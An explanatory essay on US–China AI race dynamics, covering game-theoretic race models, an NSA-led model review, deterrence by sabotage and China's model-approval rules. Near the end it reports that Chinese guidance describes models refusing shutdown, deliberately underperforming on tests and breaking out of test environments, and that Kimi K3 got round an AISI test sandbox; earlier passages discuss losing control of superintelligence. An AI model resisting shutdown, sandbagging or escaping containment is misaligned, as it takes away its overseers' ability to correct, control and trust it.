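Critics of racing think the United States and China could respond to each other in ways that leave both in more danger than if neither had hurried. They expect China to react to American policy, whereas people who judge a policy by its effect on America's lead usually treat China's behaviour as fixed. The critics draw on Cold War political science and mathematical models of races.

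### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of it. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the large navy Britain once needed to protect its shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw it as a threat, but they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

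The dilemma is worse for vulnerable states, which have to act on their fears, than for states that could survive being cheated and so can wait to see what a rival does. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought America would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, and supporters thought a temporary Soviet lead would be a catastrophe. People who disagree about racing China today often disagree about whether America would be safe if China got ahead for a while.

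Jervis argued that cooperation is also easier when defence has the advantage over attack, and when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive hacking abilities are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds a flaw so that engineers can fix it has also found a flaw that a spy could use.

### A review run by an intelligence agency

The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Officials in Washington can reasonably describe early access to these models as a head start for defenders. Officials in Beijing may see it as a foreign hacking agency getting the best hacking tools up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company that made them. Chinese banks and power companies are unlikely to be among the trusted partners who get the models next.

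A cautious Chinese official could not rule out that the NSA would spend those 30 days looking for flaws in Chinese systems, because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. The reported safeguards, such as secure facilities and logs of who used a model, would reassure American developers worried about leaks but would not reassure China.

This argument applies Jervis's theory. The review probably adds only a little to the fears China would have anyway. The NSA was spying on Chinese networks long before the order. It also had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before Trump signed the order, so it did not need a formal review to get a powerful model.

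Some American testing is also clearly defensive. The warning from Anthropic and OpenAI about widely used cryptography helps Chinese companies too, since they can switch to the newer standards as easily as American companies can. Britain's AISI publishes many of its results. By Jervis's reasoning, a civilian body such as CAISI that published its findings would alarm Beijing less than the NSA does, but it would have less expertise in advanced hacking.

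### How a race rewards cutting corners

A race can be dangerous even if neither side attacks the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses its safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so being more careful slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

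A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. When all the teams know one another's capability, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is

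*s* = Δ / *e*,

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the next team. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader chooses complete safety.

If two countries have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's advantage is 0.3. Its safety level is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%, and its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but its AI would then work less than 30% of the time, giving it an expected payoff below 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the follower 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it has no reason to try to overtake.

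The leader would risk losing if it were any more careful than this. If it raised its safety level to 0.7, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to the follower than the 0.35 it would get from the leader's success. With an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success and will take any risk to win. The leader's safety level then falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

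The next table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, with *µ* set to 1. The percentages come from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every column. More teams also make it more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one.

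Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know their own or one another's capabilities. A team that does not know how capable it is cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or just make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and when teams also know one another's capabilities, a close race becomes dangerous.

The model is useful for showing what makes a race more or less dangerous, but its percentages should not be read as forecasts. With *µ* at 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions, which makes doing so unusually tempting. Real precautions also slow development by different amounts, and a 30-day review may set a company back by much less than 30 days.

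### Whether a bigger lead allows more caution

The formula for the leader's safety level supports the case for keeping America ahead. With an enmity of 1, raising the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles its safety level and cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the same safety argument for a secure lead.

But the leader in the model gets this safety by using up its whole lead. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, both countries end up with a score of 0.2. The leader accepts this because winning by a wide margin is worth no more to it than winning narrowly. A government that wants dominance may value the wider margin more, as Trump's objection to the May draft suggests. If a country won't give up any of its lead, having one doesn't make it more cautious.

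The way a country gains its lead matters too. If America's advantage grew from 0.3 to 0.4, but its methods raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Restrictions on chips or talk of dominance could conceivably have that effect. Nobody has measured enmity between the two governments on the model's scale, so the model cannot show whether any particular policy is worth it.

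Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied rivals who can each deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. The one behind waits until it has caught up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. In those cases, a larger gap reduces the danger. A larger gap increases the danger between bitter enemies, according to a summary of this work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A longer American lead therefore makes both countries safer only if they do not become too hostile.

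### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed an assumption that had made the 2013 race especially harsh. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had the team with the highest score win every time, however small its advantage. In the newer model luck also matters, and a number called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much. If one country's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

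1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

With an advantage of 0.1, a country wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a country very little, so both countries are more careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that bitter rivals are generally safer not knowing each other's capability, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only in very decisive races. Rivals who learn each other's capability may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) was above 6, and less dangerous below that.

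Cold War history illustrates both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. America rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Accurate information might have prevented much of this. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, sped up the race by showing America that it was narrowly behind, and the US government hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

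The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's technology, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each country then bears all the drawbacks of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer precautions. This is probably closer to the situation with AI in 2026, because a criminal can download a Chinese model however carefully an American company releases its own.

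Whether Washington should publish reliable comparisons of American and Chinese models therefore depends partly on whether a lead of a few weeks could decide the race permanently. If it could, news that the lead is only 93 days might push both countries to cut corners on safety. If leads are temporary, as they are in most industries, accurate figures such as the joint American and British results for Kimi K3 should help to prevent the kind of mistake America made over Soviet missiles.

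### Whether talk of a race creates one

In these models, enmity and decisiveness are fixed, but critics of race language think politicians and executives can increase both by how they talk. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one, and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to promote other ways of talking about AI that would encourage cooperation.

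Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He worries about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Many Americans believe that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting power over the others. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". If he is right, America may be provoking the race it fears, though his claim needs checking against what Beijing says and does.

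Describing a rivalry as a race can also lead people to overlook options. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each country treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. They quote Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what people want, so Hegseth was accepting less safety in return for speed.

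They also argue that the competition has no finish line. The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but a country that builds the best AI model this month must build a better one next month. Leaders also help their rivals by showing what is possible. OpenAI revealed little about how it made o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

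This part of their case has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. A lead in AI could become permanent if AI systems started improving themselves rapidly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less confident in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They think the heavy use of AI agents to build new AI may be an early stage of rapid self-improvement.

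Other critics ask who benefits from describing AI development as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. A website funded by Marc Andreessen's firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to an earlier New Yorker report, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

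The race argument can be true even if it helps a company, and Transformer accepts that some people who make it sincerely believe it. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China. People with money and influence have used the race to argue for very different policies. Biden's officials used it to justify export controls, and Trump's used it to justify deregulation. Trump's officials also used it in the 2025 Action Plan to justify testing American models, so calling AI a race does not commit a government to weaker review.

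Supporters of racing mainly reply to the critics that China would race no matter what Americans said. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which examines the assumptions behind racing, describes this as the more common position among supporters. If they are right, America would lose time by softening its language and get nothing in return.

There is little direct evidence on how American rhetoric affects Chinese decisions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way race language could do harm.

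A more modest criticism, which is easier to defend, is that exaggerating a rival's progress can push a country into risks it would otherwise refuse, as happened when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile arsenal. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt encouraged American work on the atomic bomb, later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

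### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a government project to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind such proposals: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that, if both are true, a race would be disastrous even for the country in the lead.

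One danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, a rational Chinese government might attack American data centres before the system was ready. Another is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if it stopped obeying them, and a hurried project would have little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could use it to seize power at home and end the democracy that America had entered the race to protect.

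Supporters of racing often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call this a central part of the case for racing and reject it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma instead, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs for each country.

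| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the other country holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, about 11%, so even a fairly distrustful government should hold back.

The answer depends a lot on the value of racing while the other side holds back, which Katzke and Futerman put at only 2 because they expect war, loss of control or a coup. If it were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50% sure that the other side would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the other side no longer gives a government a reason to hold back. Much of the disagreement about racing is about whether winning would be better than a world in which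 nobody raced.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give a case in which a rational country would race. In their example, the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead, even though this risks human extinction. It would hold back only if its estimate of the Chinese danger fell below 10%.

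*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what it takes to create that kind of confidence. It models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms could also stand for the United States and China. In the model, the further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

While both firms are racing, each weighs how fast its profits would grow if it continued against how likely a disaster is. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, it continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would like to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

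If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms take long enough to find out, both may race until disaster is certain, because stopping alone would not halt the rival in time.

Each firm may also suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh examined this suspicion in a version of the model where both firms would be better off stopping immediately. When trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels of trust in between, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do.

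Better monitoring does not always help in this middle range. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to let the rival stop first, which can break an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster monitoring makes the arrangement work again.

If the American government secretly persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model after a security review, Beijing would have no evidence that Washington ever puts safety ahead of its lead. The government might act responsibly and still gain none of the trust that a public delay could have earned.

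#### How far the argument reaches

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American policymakers wanted a general technological advantage over China and were not trying to build superintelligence. A country that races for market share gives its rival much less reason to go to war. Their argument is strong against a crash programme for superintelligence, but it is little help in deciding whether a review of an ordinary commercial model should last 14 days or 90.

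They also accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian systems are nearly impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence because they expect that building it would require enormous, easily recognisable data centres, though they concede that more efficient training could change this. That caveat matters more since Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

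The assumption that winning the race would bring a decisive military advantage may also be wrong. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If so, the country that came second could still defend itself, and both countries would have less reason to race or attack.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a false fear of a first strike can still make a government quick to use its weapons in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could believe it was stronger. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that treating AI as a contest with one winner raises the risk of conflict between the two countries, possibly over Taiwan.

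### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If the two countries cannot trust each other, fear might still restrain them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

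Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a government would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Governments would therefore sabotage a project that was getting too far ahead. Since each country would expect this, neither would openly bid for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

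Alexandr Wang is a slightly surprising co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. The paper appeared less than two months later. The two positions are compatible if winning means staying ahead without seeking a monopoly, but a Chinese reader might not notice the distinction.

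An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to AGI. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first still suffers retaliation. The first country to build AGI might have no retaliation to fear if it gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Each government would then be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could. Threats of sabotage might add to this temptation by giving a country a reason to finish quickly and in secret.

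Sabotage by hacking would keep MAIM relatively peaceful because it can be quiet and limited, but the United States cannot easily leave its models open to such sabotage while protecting them from theft. If American laboratories became secure enough to keep out Chinese spies, they would also keep out most Chinese saboteurs, leaving China with physical attack as its main threat. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is either hard to believe or very dangerous.

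In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objects to treating AI's move into national security as inevitable because he thinks writers who do so help bring it about. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that governments will fear a much more powerful rival regardless of what anyone writes.

MAIM also worsens the security dilemma around the American review. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project by hacking, the NSA would probably be involved. A Chinese planner who took the proposal seriously could see the NSA's early access to powerful hacking models as preparation for an attack on China's laboratories.

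### Whether race language changes public opinion

Supporters and critics of race language both assume that it influences people. The closest thing to a direct test is a survey experiment on Americans, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. The researchers told everyone in the experiment that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some people to read a short news article, in one of three versions:

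- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all of humanity, with a quote from Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then considered two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

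Only the article with the Musk quote had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China made little difference. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most people did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives.

The experiment is limited evidence about the effect of race language because everyone read that an arms race was beginning, including people who got no article. The researchers therefore could not compare them with anyone who had not heard of a race. They also asked about weapons and cooperation, not about regulating AI companies. The survey findings predate ChatGPT by almost four years, and in the full report GovAI (2019) called them "more suggestive than conclusive". No published experiment appears to have tested whether describing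 AI as a race with China changes support for security reviews. A simple test would be to ask two random groups about the same review and mention China to only one.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of American voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China. TIME had earlier reported a poll in which large majorities doubted that America should race ahead without regulation to compete with China. In a March 2026 poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers that lobbies on AI, guardrails were also more popular than leading China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

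Americans still care about being ahead. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's description of a race for dominance.

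These results are compatible, because people can want their country to lead and also want the government to test powerful models. They disagree with the speed-first camp mainly about what to give up when the two goals conflict. But officials can't infer from a general preference for stricter rules how many weeks of delay voters would accept, and none of these polls included a question about a classified review run by the NSA.

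## How Beijing sees the race and reviews its own models

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing towards AGI. If he is right, a month of American review helps China less than the speed-first camp fears. China's published plans partly support his view. The Chinese government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, but it mostly measures leadership by how widely people use the technology.

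### What Chinese plans aim for

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese government described AI as a contest between states eight years before the White House published its own Action Plan. Beijing also wanted to be able to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025.

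The AI Plus programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025, focuses on adoption. It aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Its priorities include science, manufacturing, consumer products, public services and government. The programme has no target date for overtaking American models.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In the plan, China offered developing countries help with computing infrastructure and training, and proposed that governments build common systems for testing AI risks and share information about threats. The plan uses cooperative language but also serves a competitive purpose, because countries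 that accept Chinese help may then adopt Chinese technology and standards.

Chinese officials usually describe their approach as giving equal weight to "development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can cover political stability, hacking or an AI system that escapes its makers' control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, repeats the phrase but makes innovation and development the "first priority".

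*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also found that Chinese policy shifts between control and growth over time, depending on how strong the country's leaders think its technology and economy are. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, regulators published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version in July required only effective measures to improve the data. Washington did something similar in 2026 when it cut the review window from 90 days to 30, so fear of falling behind can apparently weaken a review in either country.

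### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and that they do not aim to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He described several races that matter more to China: making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots, cars and other machines. The robot maker Unitree, for example, said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. AI for the physical world is also a major target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

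The Wire China likewise reported no sign that China was investing heavily in a Manhattan-style project for AGI. It linked the interest in adoption to the government's wish to rely less on cheap exports for growth.

Some of the evidence on the other side comes from companies. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is a serious investment, though Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

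The government has shown interest in AGI too. In April 2023 the Politburo, a small group of the Communist Party's top leaders, called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing and several provinces have had AGI programmes since 2020 and that AI Plus added AGI-linked targets to national plans. In its view, Chinese leaders see frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as goals that support each other. This evidence is harder to judge because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

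It is also hard to tell what China would do with more computing power. Brookings, in the summary of *China is running multiple AI races*, attributes China's focus on races other than AGI to industry constraints as well as Beijing's priorities. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to work on cheap models whether or not it would prefer to build the most powerful ones. Chinese spending therefore shows no American-sized push for AGI, but it is weaker evidence that nobody in Beijing wants one.

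For an American security review, a developer's motive matters less than what its model can do, because a company trying to sell a better programming assistant can build a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How a Chinese chatbot gets approved

China's review is compulsory and older than America's. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

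A company that wants to launch one goes through four main steps.

1. It assesses the service itself or hires a third party to do so. The assessors check the training data, the model's answers and safeguards such as keyword filters.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The file includes the company's test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. The company also gives officials a way to use the model.
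3. Provincial officials read the file and question the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC's national office for a final review.
4. The CAC adds an approved service to a public list, and the company can launch it. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

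A company cannot lawfully launch the service until this process, which officials call "filing", is over, so it works much like a licence. An employee of a Chinese AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. That is longer than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, and perhaps longer than the 90 days that Trump rejected.

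The delay affects the race less than this comparison suggests, because the measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore use an unapproved model for its own research. It can also publish the weights without first launching a chatbot at home, so developers abroad can download the model while the company's Chinese customers may wait months for the CAC's approval.

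### What the tests look for

TC260 published the detailed test requirements in February 2024, and they became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, religion, sex, age |
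| Commercial wrongdoing | 5 | Copyright violations, stolen trade secrets |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, harm to health |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

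Politics is central to this system. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022) and its draft rules on generative AI (2023). But the tests also cover fraud, privacy and discrimination, which regulators in democracies worry about too.

The 31 risks do not include the ability to carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The drafters mentioned malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves only as things developers should watch. A question about making a bomb would probably fall under terrorism, but assessors would check whether the model refuses to answer, whereas American and British cyber testers switch the refusals off.

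### Growing concern about dangerous models

TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. But in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called that version high-level and very light on AI safety topics. The second version, a year later, warned of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

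In the third version, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 drew on more recent events. The document describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of test environments and hacked real systems. TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that defences based on fixed rules may fail. It also sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself, and asks whether people will be able to predict or control where this leads.

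TC260 criticises both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders have trouble checking them. Chinese companies have published many open models, but TC260 says that users can weaken or remove the safeguards in such models and that the developer cannot update every copy.

The framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that it is not a binding law but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, reposted by 华侨网, 2026). TC260's earlier generative AI document also began as technical guidance before it became a national standard, so parts of the framework may follow.

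Chinese regulators have also issued more specific rules:

- In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies set up ethics reviews for AI research, under which institutions mainly review their own projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.
- In May, the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions with the user.
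- By July, regulators had adopted rules for human-like chatbots, which Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, saw as part of a move from broad principles to operational requirements. Minors may not have virtual romantic partners, and adults must get a reminder every two hours that they are talking to a machine.

Little of Beijing's review of its own models tests for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described its concerns as problems such as data leaks and invented facts. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) found that rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries had intensified enforcement that year.

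China also has no obvious equivalent of AISI. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and described it as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concluded that Beijing still lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. At least nine ministries, agencies and networks have some claim to the work. The paper found similar confusion in Washington.

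Planned AI legislation could cover the open models that filing misses if it requires testing before release. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, already requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision. The legislature put a wider AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system.

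### What Chinese companies have started to do

Companies have moved faster than the regulators in some respects. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, listed several steps that Chinese developers took in the autumn of 2026:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests of frontier risks by independent evaluators. No other major Chinese AI company had done this.
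- DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to study whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

To show how unusual this was, Thorbecke cited an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

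These steps are encouraging, but some are stronger evidence of caution than others. Tencent's report is probably the most useful, since other researchers can examine it. Alibaba may have closed its best model to make money from it. Even after Moonshot's reduction, K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had got round the restrictions of an AISI test environment in August.

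A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable forms of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that AI that can improve itself will require international cooperation.

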